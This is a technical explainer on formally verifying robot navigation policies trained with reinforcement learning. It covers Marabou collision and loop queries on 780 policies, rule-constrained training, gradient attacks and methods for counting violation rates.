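Under the assumptions of the repetition argument, the robot can't forever repeat a longer pattern, such as two turns to the right and then two to the left. This follows from an argument that is independent of the study. While the robot turns on the spot, the policy's action depends only on which of the twelve headings the robot has. Suppose it turns right several times and then turns left for the first time. The left turn takes it back to the previous heading, where it turned right before, so it turns right again, reaches the heading where it turned left, and keeps alternating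 between the two.

A single change of direction is therefore enough to trap the robot. If it never changes direction and never moves forward, it goes through a full cycle. A robot that turns on the spot forever therefore always follows one of the two patterns, and longer sequences need no queries beyond the three loop queries. Mixed sequences become possible again if the robot has memory or noisy readings, because it may then act differently at the same heading.

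The bounds on the readings still exclude some loops. P requires every reading to be at least 0.2, to leave room for all three actions, so the queries do not cover a robot that spins forever 15 cm from a wall. The bounds also admit at least one case that no policy could escape. The study describes the full-cycle property as applying when the robot has at least one escape direction, but the printed constraints do not require one. Twelve posts at a distance of 0.2, one on each beam, stand about 10 cm apart, too close for the robot to pass between them. A verifier could return this arrangement as a SAT answer, and a tally of SAT answers would include it as a violation, though anyone who reads the twelve returned distances will notice that the robot is trapped.

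Loops with forward moves are a much larger omission. Suppose a policy alternates between moving forward and turning right. After 24 decisions, the robot has driven around a twelve-sided polygon with 5 cm sides and returned to its starting position and heading. It keeps repeating this loop, which is about 19 cm across, hardly wider than the robot itself. None of the three loop queries applies, because the robot never makes two turns in a row.

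A query for this loop would need 24 copies of the network, with 768 ReLUs in total, but the main obstacle is the missing map. Without a map, the readings after a forward step are unknown, except in an empty hall, where every reading stays at 1. Even there, the new target distance and angle depend on the old ones through square roots and trigonometric functions, which an encoding with only linear equations and ReLUs has to approximate.

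A policy can also fail without looping. It passes all three loop queries if it drives away from the target in a straight line or wanders through a building without ever repeating itself.

### Solving times and later work

Amir and colleagues report that Marabou typically needed minutes for a query with two decisions and hours for one with twelve. Timeouts affected 9.6% of all queries, and all of them occurred on the twelve-decision queries, which check for a full cycle. If every policy went through all six queries (three for collisions, three for loops), two of the six were full-cycle queries, and roughly 29% of those timed out. In those cases, it is unknown whether the policy has a full cycle.

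The sliding window reduces the free inputs of the full cycle from 108 to 14, but all 384 ReLUs remain. In the worst case, a solver would have to check about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ combinations of ReLU states, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for two decisions.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, separate step-wise methods, which analyse a single decision, from multi-step methods, which analyse behaviour over time. They list Marabou among the step-wise tools and conclude that step-wise methods cannot capture how a robot's decisions and their consequences build on each other. The loop queries are a partial exception. Linear equations describe exactly how turning on the spot changes the inputs, so a step-wise tool can answer a question about twelve decisions by using copies of the network. The method also avoids the approximation errors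 that, according to the survey, grow with the number of steps in multi-step analyses that compute reachable sets. Its drawbacks are the solving time and the restriction to turns.

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) also analyses from one to eight TurtleBot decisions together, to find a small set of inputs that is enough to determine the robot's actions. Some of its searches also ran out of time. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun the loop queries or extended them to loops with forward moves, so the solving times above still come from the original study. The code and the trained policies are public, so it would be fairly easy to test whether newer verifiers could finish the queries that timed out.

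## What checking 780 trained policies found

Amir and colleagues used Marabou to check 780 policies and found a violation in 778 of them. Every policy had a success rate of at least 96% in training, so the training results gave no reason to prefer one over another. Checking this many policies was practical because Marabou usually answers a collision query in seconds, although loop queries take longer. They first released the study in May 2022 and last revised it in January 2023.

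### How the policies came about

The study used one network design and one reward, and varied the training algorithm, the random seed and the length of training. The three algorithms represent the main families of deep reinforcement learning.

DDQN (double deep Q-network) trains the network to estimate, for each action, the total future reward that would follow from it. After each step it moves its estimate Q for the chosen action toward

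r + γ · (the highest Q among the next actions)

where r is the reward just received and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each of the policy's three scores is such an estimate.

Reinforce, which doesn't use these estimates, turns the scores into probabilities, picks the robot's actions at random according to them, and then makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also adjusts probabilities, but it trains a second network to estimate how promising a situation is, and it limits how far one update can change the policy.

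All three algorithms received the same reward. With t for the distance to the target before an action and t′ for the distance after it, the robot earned

r = 3 · (t − t′) − 0.001

at every ordinary step, plus 1 for reaching the target and minus 1 for a collision. The constant 0.001 encourages short routes.

Turning on the spot leaves the distance unchanged, so the penalty for each turn is 0.001. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the total penalty for turning endlessly is 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for an immediate crash. A looping robot also misses the reward for arriving, which is a much larger loss, but this has little effect on training if the loop occurs only in rare surroundings.

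For each algorithm, the study trained with 52 random seeds and kept five policies from each run, saved after different numbers of training episodes, for a total of 260. Policies from the same run have much in common, so the 260 are not independent samples. A gap of a few percentage points between two algorithms could easily be due to chance in the 52 training runs for each.

Checking the 780 policies took 4,680 queries, six per policy. Each query had a limit of 12 hours and 2 GB of memory, and none ran out of memory.

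### The results for each query

Each cell in the table gives the number of policies with a SAT answer (a violation), the number with an UNSAT answer, and the number with neither.

| Query | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle 30° left | 259 / 1 / 0 | 255 / 5 / 0 | 196 / 64 / 0 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 / 12 / 0 | 254 / 6 / 0 | 197 / 63 / 0 |
| Collision, obstacle 30° right | 258 / 2 / 0 | 252 / 8 / 0 | 207 / 53 / 0 |
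| Alternating loop | 260 / 0 / 0 | 145 / 115 / 0 | 214 / 45 / 1 |
| Full cycle to the left | 56 / 77 / 127 | 5 / 185 / 70 | 26 / 198 / 36 |
| Full cycle to the right | 56 / 61 / 143 | 120 / 97 / 43 | 30 / 198 / 32 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violate at least one collision property: all 260 trained with DDQN, 256 of those trained with Reinforce and 236 of those trained with PPO. Among the 28 policies without a known collision, 26 can loop endlessly. The other two were trained with PPO.

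These numbers don't contradict the success rates, because a single bad input is enough for SAT, however rarely a robot would meet it.

If passing one collision query were unrelated to passing the others, about 3 of the 260 PPO policies would have passed all three, but 24 did. Some training runs apparently produced a generally cautious robot, while others produced one that drives too close on every side. About one PPO policy in six was free of alternating loops, so if caution and looping were unrelated, we would expect about four of the 24 to pass the alternating-loop query. Only two passed all the loop queries, but the numbers are too small to tell whether caution makes loops more likely.

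### Which algorithm did best

On each of the three collision queries, between 75% and 80% of PPO policies had violations, compared with at least 95% of DDQN and Reinforce policies. Reinforce did best on alternating loops, with violations in 55.8% of its policies, compared with 82.3% for PPO and 100% for DDQN. PPO is therefore not the obvious choice when the main concern is a robot getting stuck.

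The comparison of full cycles is less certain because Marabou left 270 of the 520 DDQN cycle queries undecided. Amir and colleagues report violation rates of 44.8% for DDQN, 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO, pooling left and right cycles and counting only the queries that Marabou decided. Counting every undecided query as UNSAT gives the lowest possible rate, and counting every one as SAT gives the highest.

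| Algorithm | SAT | UNSAT | Undecided | Published rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 112 | 138 | 270 | 44.8% | 21.5% to 73.5% |
| Reinforce | 125 | 282 | 113 | 30.7% | 24.0% to 45.8% |
| PPO | 56 | 396 | 68 | 12.4% | 10.8% to 23.8% |

PPO has fewer violations than Reinforce even if all of its undecided queries are violations, though only by one (124 against Reinforce's 125 certain violations). PPO very likely has fewer than DDQN too, but this is not certain. For DDQN to have fewer, at least 57 of PPO's 68 undecided queries would have to be violations, and at most 11 of DDQN's 270.

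It is unclear whether DDQN or Reinforce has the higher rate. Queries that run for 12 hours may well be UNSAT more often than other queries, because only an UNSAT answer requires the verifier to rule out every case. If all the undecided queries were UNSAT, DDQN's rate would be slightly lower than Reinforce's, the reverse of the published order.

Of Reinforce's 125 confirmed cycles, 120 turn to the right, which the pooled rate also doesn't show. The other two algorithms showed no such imbalance, so the reward alone can't explain it, and the study gives no cause. Because nearly all of these cycles turn the same way, they come from at least 120 different policies, or 46% of those trained with Reinforce. DDQN's 112 confirmed cycles come from at most 112 policies, or 43%. So more Reinforce policies than DDQN policies have a confirmed cycle, although Reinforce's published rate is 14 percentage points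 lower.

Amir and colleagues cautiously describe PPO's policies as more robust in unusual situations, which does not necessarily mean that they perform better in ordinary ones.

### What the slack margin leaves out

The collision queries, like the loop queries, count a violation only if the bad action's score exceeds the other actions' scores by the slack margin. This margin differs widely between the three algorithms.

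| Algorithm | Collision (1 decision) | Alternating loop (2) | Full cycle (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.0035 |
| Reinforce | 1.904 | 0.952 | 0.159 |
| PPO | 4.821 | 2.411 | 0.402 |

The margins differ so much because the scores mean different things. DDQN's scores estimate future reward, which is usually similar for neighbouring actions. The scores from Reinforce and PPO have no natural scale, and only the differences between them matter.

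An UNSAT answer to a collision query therefore doesn't rule out collisions from forward steps whose lead is smaller than the margin. The margin is the 75th percentile of the leads in the sampled decisions, so about three quarters of those decisions fell below it. This means the query excludes forward steps that are as clear-cut as most of the robot's usual choices.

If a PPO policy's scores feed the usual softmax function, which converts differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, a lead of 4.821 makes an action about 124 times as likely as the runner-up. With a lead just below the margin, a policy facing an obstacle 15 cm away could drive forward about 98% of the time, even when sampling from these probabilities, and the query would still return UNSAT.

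The margin also makes the result depend on the scale of a policy's scores, which has no effect on the robot's behaviour. Suppose a PPO policy gives the scores F = 6, L = 1 and R = 0 in front of an obstacle. Forward leads by 5, which counts as a violation. If we halve all the weights and constants of the output layer, the scores become 3, 0.5 and 0. The robot still behaves the same in every situation, but the lead is now 2.5 and no longer counts as a violation. Using one margin for all 260 policies of an algorithm therefore favours those with small scores.

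Marabou may not have used these margins. The queries in the study's appendix have no slack term and give the condition for a collision simply as F > L and F > R. If the verifier received the queries in that form, an UNSAT answer covers every forward step within the query's bounds. But the printed formulas are more likely a simplification, because the study gives the margins to three decimals along with the rule for dividing them. The query files would show which is true. Amir and colleagues put a first archive of 459 MB online in May 2022, and *Artifact for Paper* (2022), a 1.8 GB archive for use on virtual machines, followed in December.

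If the margins did apply, the violation counts of 752 and 778 are minimums, because any input that violates a property with the margin also violates it without. Some UNSAT answers could change to SAT once the margin is removed. PPO received 180 of the 214 UNSAT answers on collision queries, so its lead on collisions could shrink, and even the two policies with no violations found might turn out to have a flaw. Collision queries usually finish in seconds, so repeating all 214 without a margin should take little time.

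### Choosing among the policies that pass

A policy that never moves forward passes every collision query, so filtering for safety can favour overly cautious policies. Amir and colleagues found that policies without collisions took very different routes to the same target. Some passed close to obstacles and arrived quickly, others made long detours, and some kept so far from obstacles that they could not reach the target. Even policies trained with the same algorithm differed in this way, which suggests that chance in training accounts for some of the variation.

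To measure the difference, the study gave each policy a bravery score. The verifier checked whether the policy ever drives forward in a situation where it is safe to do so. The researchers varied the distance to an obstacle straight ahead to find the shortest distance at which the policy still moves forward. The score is the inverse of that distance, so a braver policy scores higher.

A binary search between 0.18 and 1 metre finds the smallest obstacle distance at which the policy can move forward, to within a centimetre. The first query checks whether any input with the obstacle at 0.59 metres or closer makes the policy move forward. If one does, the smallest distance is at most 0.59 metres, and otherwise it is larger. Each query halves the remaining interval, so seven are enough. Almost all the searches finished within minutes.

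The two surviving policies had distances of 0.42 and 0.88 metres, or scores of about 2.4 and 1.1. The second policy drives forward only when almost the full one-metre range of its lidar is clear. If its target lies 50 cm in front of a wall and the robot approaches the wall squarely, it stops driving forward 88 cm from the wall, 38 cm short of the target, and has to find another angle of approach. Amir and colleagues warn that such caution can lower the success rate considerably when an obstacle is close to the target. But this policy also passed the 96% threshold in training, so its training arenas probably rarely required it to drive close to a wall.

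The score measures a policy's boldest behavior. A distance of 0.42 means that at least one combination of the other readings and the target's direction makes the policy move forward with an obstacle 42 cm ahead. With the target elsewhere, the same policy may not move forward even at 60 cm. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee short routes, but a low score shows that the policy is cautious in every case the query covers.

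Choosing the policy with the best of 780 test scores partly rewards luck, and that score usually drops when someone repeats the test, whereas a proof holds for the chosen policy regardless of how many others failed. The proof still covers only the six properties on the list, with all the gaps described in the previous two sections.

The filter's main drawback is its computing time. About 450 queries hit the time limit, and those alone took about 5,400 hours. Comparing algorithms required running every query, but someone who only wants a usable policy can run the quick collision queries first and drop each policy at its first violation. Only 28 policies would then reach the loop queries, leaving at most 56 of the 1,560 full-cycle queries to run.

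*Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, a February 2026 doctoral thesis by Marzari, one of the study's co-authors, uses the alternating loop as its opening example of a robot that performs well and still fails. The thesis applies verification after training, to choose between models, and during training, to guide the learning. Its applications include medical procedures.

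### Policies that lose a property with more training

Amir and colleagues used the five checkpoints from each seed to test whether longer training reliably fixes a policy that fails a query. They looked for families in which an earlier checkpoint satisfied a full-cycle property and a later one violated it, even though all the checkpoints met the 96% threshold.

The study found 21 cases of instability with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and 1 with PPO. It describes these both as unstable families and as alternations, and it tested each of the 52 families on two properties (left and right cycles). If it counted each property separately, these are about 20%, 10% and 1% of 104 possible cases.

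The ranking matches how the algorithms work. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, so a late update is less likely to overturn behaviour learned earlier. DDQN uses the same weights to estimate values in every situation, so an update that improves one estimate may change which action scores highest in another situation.

Undecided queries make the counts miss some losses, because a family counts only if Marabou proved the property for one checkpoint and refuted it for a later one. This affects DDQN most, so its count of 21 is probably too low. The slack margin may inflate the counts for the other two algorithms. If a policy's scores grow during training while its choices stay the same, a loop that fell short of the margin can later exceed it, and the verifier reports a loss that never happened. This explanation is least convincing for DDQN, the least stable of the three, because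 its margin for full cycles is only 0.0035.

A proof holds only for the exact weights that were verified. After another hour of training it may no longer hold, even if the success rate hasn't visibly changed. It makes sense to save checkpoints regularly and verify each candidate, since the best one may not be the last.

### Training with explicit rules

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) tried to train better policies from the start instead of filtering out bad ones afterward. The study shares several authors with the 780-policy experiment and used the same kind of robot, nine inputs, three actions and reward. Its networks had 32 units in each hidden layer, twice as many as before, and the team trained all of them with PPO or a modified version of it.

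The researchers had noticed three bad habits in policies with a success rate of about 95%, and wrote a rule against each:

- After a turn in one direction, the robot must not turn in the other direction until it has moved forward.
- The robot must not turn more than 180° in one direction without moving forward, because turning the other way would be shorter.
- If the target is straight ahead and the way is clear, the robot must not turn.

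Each rule is a small program that runs alongside the simulation, tracks the robot's actions, and marks certain next actions as blocked. For example, after a left turn, the first rule blocks right turns until the robot moves forward. The robot can still choose a blocked action during training, but doing so adds to a penalty.

The training algorithm then has to weigh this cost against the reward. It maximises

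(expected reward) − Σ λₖ · (violations of rule k − allowed violations of rule k)

where the weight λₖ grows as long as the policy breaks rule k more often than allowed, and shrinks otherwise. This is the standard Lagrangian method. In practice, the weights can grow so fast that the policy learns to obey the rules and forgets about the target. Corsi and colleagues therefore limited the weights of all the rules together to one half, gave the rest to the reward, and let the weights change only while the success rate over the last 100 episodes was above 60%.

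In simulation, the baseline policies, trained with ordinary PPO, broke the three rules about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode, while the rule-trained policies hardly ever broke them. The average success rate rose from 87% for the baseline policies to 95% for the rule-trained ones. Training with the unmodified Lagrangian method also reduced violations, but the success rate stayed low.

Corsi and colleagues then used Marabou to check 60 policies of each kind, all with a success rate of at least 85%. Each query had a limit of 36 hours and 6 GB of memory. The cells again give SAT, UNSAT and undecided results.

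| Rule | Ordinary training | Training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 60 / 0 / 0 | 22 / 38 / 0 |
| No turn of more than 180° | 51 / 0 / 9 | 0 / 41 / 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 34 / 17 |

The verifier proved none of the rules for any baseline policy. For the rule-trained policies, it proved 113 of the 180 rule-policy pairs and refuted 31. Even if all 36 undecided pairs were violations, the improvement would still be large. The violation rate for the third rule, for example, would have fallen from 100% to 43%.

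But simulated runs can't prove that a policy always follows the first rule. The rule-trained policies had almost stopped turning back and forth in simulation, yet 22 of the 60 still do so for some combination of readings. Training penalises only the mistakes that occur, and the method tolerates a small number of them.

A policy that satisfies the first of these rules, never turning back and forth, cannot enter an alternating loop, and one that satisfies the second, never turning more than 180°, cannot complete a full cycle. A deterministic robot that turns on the spot forever must do one or the other, so a policy that satisfies both rules cannot get stuck turning on the spot, at least for the readings the queries cover. Of the 60 rule-trained policies, 38 provably satisfy the first rule and 41 the second, so at least 19 satisfy both. None of the baseline policies satisfies the first rule.

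After six left turns, the first rule forbids turning right and the second forbids turning further left, so the robot can only move forward. This normally doesn't trap it, because it now faces back along the path of its last forward move, which is free unless something has moved into it. Only a robot that has not yet moved forward might face a wall.

However, none of the three rules concerns collisions. The higher success rate suggests fewer crashes in simulation, but the 752 policies with a collision flaw had equally reassuring success rates. Corsi and colleagues write that their analysis proves the agents safe to deploy in any environment, which goes well beyond what they checked. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that the method does not guarantee safe policies. A fair comparison would run the three collision queries on the same 120 networks. The rules might even make collisions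 more likely in some situations, since all three forbid certain turns, and turning is the robot's only way of avoiding an obstacle.

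## How much of the sensor space fails: attacks, test runs and counting

Marabou found a collision flaw in 752 of the 780 policies, although each had reached the target in at least 96% of simulated runs. Before using such a policy, an engineer would want to know how many inputs fail and how often the robot will meet them, which a SAT answer does not show.

### Searching with a gradient attack

A gradient attack is a cheap way to look for a bad input. The gradient shows, for each input of a network, how a score changes when that input rises slightly. The attack starts from some allowed input and repeatedly makes small changes that favour the bad action. Amir and colleagues ran one such attack, the Basic Iterative Method, on all 780 policies and the three collision queries. For the obstacle straight ahead, it works as follows:

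1. Start at the centre of every input's range. The blocked beam reads 0.16, the other six beams and the target distance are 0.6, and the target angle is 0.5.
2. Compute the gradient of a function that grows as the forward score gains on the turning scores.
3. Move every input by 0.01 in the direction that increases this function, however steep or shallow the slope.
4. Put any input that has left its range back on the nearest bound.
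5. Repeat up to 40 times, and report a violation if "forward" leads by the slack margin.

Marabou decided every collision query, so the difference between its count and the attack's count is the number of violations that the attack missed.

| Algorithm | Violations found by the attack | Violations found by Marabou | Share found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 | 88% |
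| PPO | 345 | 600 | 58% |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 | 67% |

An attack that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. A designer who treated that result as a pass would accept 919 of the 2,340 combinations of policy and query, and 705 of those (77%) have a violation. For DDQN, 360 of the 375 accepted combinations have one. The attack also distorts the comparison between algorithms. It found violations in 52% of queries for DDQN and 86% for Reinforce, which makes DDQN look much safer, whereas Marabou found violations in 98% for both.

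These numbers come from one fairly weak attack. Forty steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.4, so the free beams reach the ends of their range only if they move in the same direction at every step. The target angle has to stay between 0.1 and 0.9, so a fifth of all target directions are never tried.

Starting only at the centre weakens the attack more. The toy network from the first section takes two readings, a and b, each between 0.2 and 1, and outputs ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). An output of 0.5 or more counts as a violation. At the centre, both readings are 0.6, so both ReLUs receive 0. Common deep-learning software assigns a ReLU a slope of 0 there, so the gradient is zero and the attack does not move in any of its 40 steps. If it starts at a = 0.61 and b = 0.6, the output grows by 0.02 per step and the attack succeeds after 25 steps.

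A trained policy's gradient is rarely exactly zero, but the attack can still get stuck at a local peak where forward loses, even though a violation lies beyond a dip in the scores. The usual remedy is to restart from many random points. If each random start has a 5% chance of leading to a violation, the probability that 100 starts all fail is about 0.6%. Amir and colleagues used one start per query, so their comparison doesn't show how many of the 705 missed violations more starts would have found. The attack can't return UNSAT, no matter how many starts it uses.

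The comparison also leaves out the loop queries, because Amir and colleagues consider gradient methods unsuitable for several decisions in a row. This seems too pessimistic for alternating loops, where the sliding window leaves ten free inputs. An attack could adjust them to increase the smaller of the two turning leads.

### What test runs without a failure establish

Unlike an attack, which looks for the worst input, a test run samples ordinary ones. If a policy fails in a share p of all runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After n runs without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

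Corsi and colleagues tested 25 policies for 500 episodes each in Jumping World, their small grid world, and none collided. For each policy, the rule gives an upper limit on the collision rate of 3/500, or 0.6% of episodes. A policy that collides once in 200 episodes would be consistent with this result. To bring the limit down to one episode in 10,000, an engineer would need 30,000 episodes without a collision.

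Each episode contained 200 to 300 actions, for a total of about 120,000 per policy. That total should not be used for n because the actions within an episode are not independent. A policy that passes an obstacle safely receives nearly the same readings on the next step.

The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. If the simulator never generates narrow table legs, even a million successful runs don't show whether the policy avoids them.

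Choosing among many policies weakens the guarantee further. If 780 policies each fail in 1% of runs and an engineer tests each one 300 times, about 38 of them will show no failure by chance. To be 95% sure that none of them passes, the engineer has to use a failure-rate limit of about 9.7/n instead of 3/n, which requires roughly 970 runs per policy.

### Scoring whole runs against rules about time

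Counting crashes misses much of what happens in a run. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) checks recorded runs against rules about behaviour over time. It needs only the recordings, so it works even when a policy's weights are secret or its network is too large for a verifier. It is intended for regulators, who often have to judge a system without access to its internals.

The rules are in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "whenever A happens, B must follow within 50 steps". For a TurtleBot 3 in simulation, Sakano and colleagues wrote three:

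- After a sharp turn, the robot must turn gently again within 50 steps and keep doing so for at least 5.
- The robot must reach its target within 800 steps.
- If the robot comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle, it must be at least 0.5 m away again within 50 steps.

Each run gets a score for each rule, positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For the obstacle rule, we take each moment of the run, find the largest distance to the nearest obstacle over the next 50 steps, and subtract 0.5 m. The lowest of these values is the score. The worst score Sakano and colleagues report for this rule is −0.23, which means the robot stayed within 27 cm of an obstacle for 50 steps or until the run ended.

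They scored a deliberately undertrained policy, changed its reward to penalise the behaviour that broke the rules, and trained it further.

| Rule | Runs that satisfy it, before and after | Worst score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No long sharp turns | 9% → 36% | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Target within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −1.66 → −0.88 |
| No lingering near obstacles | 45% → 67% | −0.23 → −0.22 |

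(One caption puts the improvement on the turning rule at 53%. The figures show 27 percentage points, and 53 is the gain for a speed limit in the racing game that the study also covers.)

After retraining, more runs satisfy the obstacle rule, but the worst run is almost as bad as before. This is a reason to report the worst score alongside the average. However, the worst score depends on which runs were sampled, as does whether a crash appears.

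The 800-step rule catches failures that the loop queries miss. A robot that circles forever by alternating between moving forward and turning right violates the rule, and so does one that wanders without repeating itself. But the check covers only the recorded runs. Sakano and colleagues write that their approach does not address coverage or rare events, so the limit of 3/n still applies. If 100 recorded runs all satisfy a rule, the policy may still break it in up to 3% of runs.

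### The violation rate

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, proposed measuring how much of the input space fails. The violation rate is the share, by volume, of the allowed inputs on which the policy breaks the property:

violation rate = (volume of the inputs that satisfy P and lead to Q) / (volume of the inputs that satisfy P)

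The safe rate is 100% minus the violation rate. An UNSAT answer means the violation rate is zero, but after a SAT answer it could be anywhere from just above zero to 100%.

For the toy network, we can calculate the violation rate by comparing areas. The possible pairs of readings form a square with sides of 0.8. The violations, where the readings differ by at least 0.5, fill two right triangles in opposite corners, each with legs of 0.3. The triangles' total area is 0.09 and the square's is 0.64, so the violation rate is about 14.1%.

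Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, showed how to obtain such a rate for any network that a complete verifier can handle. Their method gives the verifier two queries for each region of inputs. The first is the usual one, which checks whether any input in the region violates the property. The second reverses Q to check whether any input there satisfies it.

- If the answer to the first question is UNSAT, the whole region is safe.
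- If the answer to the second question is UNSAT, the whole region violates the property.
- If both answers are SAT, the region contains both kinds of input, so the method cuts it in half and repeats the questions for each half.

At the end, the method adds up the sizes of the regions that violate the property. The safe regions are also useful, because the policy provably satisfies the property everywhere in them.

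In the toy network, the region where both readings lie between 0.2 and 0.6 is entirely safe, since they cannot differ by more than 0.4. The region with a between 0.9 and 1 and b between 0.2 and 0.3 fails completely, since the readings differ by at least 0.6. Any region that the line a − b = 0.5 cuts through contains both safe and failing inputs, and however many times the method splits it, some of the pieces still contain both. The method therefore needs a smallest step, or splitting would never end.

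Marzari and colleagues therefore count points on a grid. Their example is a small network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, so a grid spacing of 0.01 gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. A negative output counts as a violation, and this happens at 8,951 of the points, for a violation rate of 87.7%.

The grid also introduces a small error. For the toy network, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 6,561 points, of which 992 are violations. That is 15.1%, above the true 14.1%, because grid points on the edges of the triangles count in full. A spacing of 0.001 gives 14.2%.

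### Why counting is harder than finding one violation

A verifier can stop at the first violation it finds, but counting violations means accounting for all of them. Marzari and colleagues proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in #P, the class of problems that count the solutions to NP problems.

The proof reuses the construction with which Katz and colleagues showed that verification is NP-complete. It turns a logical formula into a network. Take the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). The network computes

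y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃))

If any part of the clause is true, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0, and y is 1. If all three parts are false, which happens only for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, y is 0. A formula with n clauses needs n such units, and their outputs add up to n exactly when every clause is true.

If Q is the condition that the sum equals n, each violating input matches exactly one way of making the formula true, and the example has seven. A fast method for counting violations would therefore also count the solutions of such formulas quickly, a problem that Leslie Valiant showed to be #P-complete in 1979. The argument needs this one-to-one match because the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete. It also assumes that each input is 0 or 1, which Marzari and colleagues say they can relax with a finer grid.

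Exact counting is slow even for small networks. With two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each, it took between 196 and 234 minutes for two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours for five. The TurtleBot policy has half as many ReLUs but nine inputs.

### Bounding the count by random halving

CountingProVe, the approximate method that Marzari and colleagues propose, counts exactly in only one small part of the input space and scales up the result. One round works as follows:

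1. Sample inputs that violate the property, and cut the space at their median along one input, so that about half of the violations fall on each side.
2. Keep one side, chosen by a fair coin, and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count.
4. After s cuts, multiply the number of violations in that region by 2ˢ, convert it to a share of the whole space, and reduce the result slightly by multiplying it by 2^(−β).

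The method runs t rounds and reports the smallest result as a lower bound on the violation rate.

The bound is valid even if the cuts are uneven. Suppose a region contains eight violations, and a cut puts three on one side and five on the other. Doubling the count on the chosen side gives 6 or 10, and the average is 8, the correct number. The average stays correct after any number of cuts, so the average result of a round is the true rate times 2^(−β).

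Markov's inequality turns this average into a guarantee. A quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Here c is 2^β, so a single round overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). Marzari and colleagues chose β = 0.02, which makes this limit 98.6%, so one round guarantees almost nothing. But the smallest of t results is too high only if all of them are, and with t = 350 the probability of that is at most 2^(−7), or 0.8%.

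Running the method with Q reversed gives a lower bound on the safe rate and thus an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues claim 99% confidence for the interval between the two bounds. Each bound has that confidence separately, but either could be wrong, so a conservative confidence level for the pair is about 98.4%.

For a network with a true rate of 55.22%, the method returned an interval from 54.13% to 57.5% in 34 minutes, while exact counting took 196 minutes. For networks with five and ten inputs, where exact counting ran out of time, the method took between two and five hours and gave intervals three to five percentage points wide. Uneven cuts widen the interval, but it remains valid. The interval for the first network was 13.8 points wide when 500,000 sampled points were used to choose each cut, and 2.2 points wide with 5 million.

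These intervals are too wide for a policy that rarely fails. Marzari and colleagues also ran the method on five aircraft collision-avoidance networks for a property known to hold. The true rate was therefore zero, but the upper bounds were between 2.3% and 2.9%. Corsi and colleagues report the same weakness for rates below about 1%, and in those cases they repeated the analysis with a formal tool.

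Plain random sampling is a simpler and, by a rough calculation, stronger alternative. We could draw 1.5 million inputs uniformly from the allowed region, as many points as the method samples to choose a single cut, and run the network on each. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the violation rate within about 0.13 percentage points of the observed share at 99% confidence. If none of the inputs violates the property, the rate is below 0.0002% at 95% confidence. The whole test takes seconds for small networks. A verifier is worth the extra computation when we need to know that the rate is exactly zero, or which regions contain no violations, because sampling cannot establish either.

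### Where navigation policies fail

Corsi and colleagues call their version of the violation rate the adversarial rate. They measured it for mapless navigation policies with success rates of 94% to 98%, then started more simulated runs near the violating inputs.

| Training algorithm | Policies | Collisions in ordinary runs | Adversarial rate | Collisions when starting near violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
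| PPO | 5 | 1–2% | 0.8–2.8% | 17–23% |
| TD3 | 4 | 1–2% | 1.0–6.5% | 12–34% |

A small share of the input space therefore has a large effect once the robot is close to it. The danger comes from the particular network, not from a difficult starting point such as one next to an obstacle. When the other four policies started from the violating inputs of one PPO policy, they collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as usual. Knowing one policy's bad inputs therefore does little to predict another's, even if both had the same training.

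Across the four TD3 policies, the collision rate in runs near violating inputs rises with the adversarial rate, from 12% at an adversarial rate of 1.0% to 34% at 6.5%. The PPO policies show no such pattern. The one with the lowest adversarial rate (0.8%) collided in 19% of these runs, and the one with the highest (2.8%) collided in 21%. The adversarial rate measures the size of the unsafe regions, and a small region can be as dangerous to enter as a large one.

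Jumping World gives the most detailed picture of where the unsafe regions lie, because its grid cells are easy to draw on a map. Policies with the same training and similar success rates had violations in different parts of the grid. The regions also moved as training continued. Across four snapshots of one policy, taken 20 updates apart, the value for the worst cell, near the bottom left, fell from 0.069 to 0.029, while the value for a cell near the top right rose from 0.001 to 0.034.

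Corsi and colleagues conclude that repairing an unsafe region during training may only move the problem elsewhere. In these snapshots, each map resembles the one before, so a repair might last for a while. They did not map the unsafe regions for the navigation task. The evidence that violations cluster in that task is indirect and comes from the extra runs in the table.

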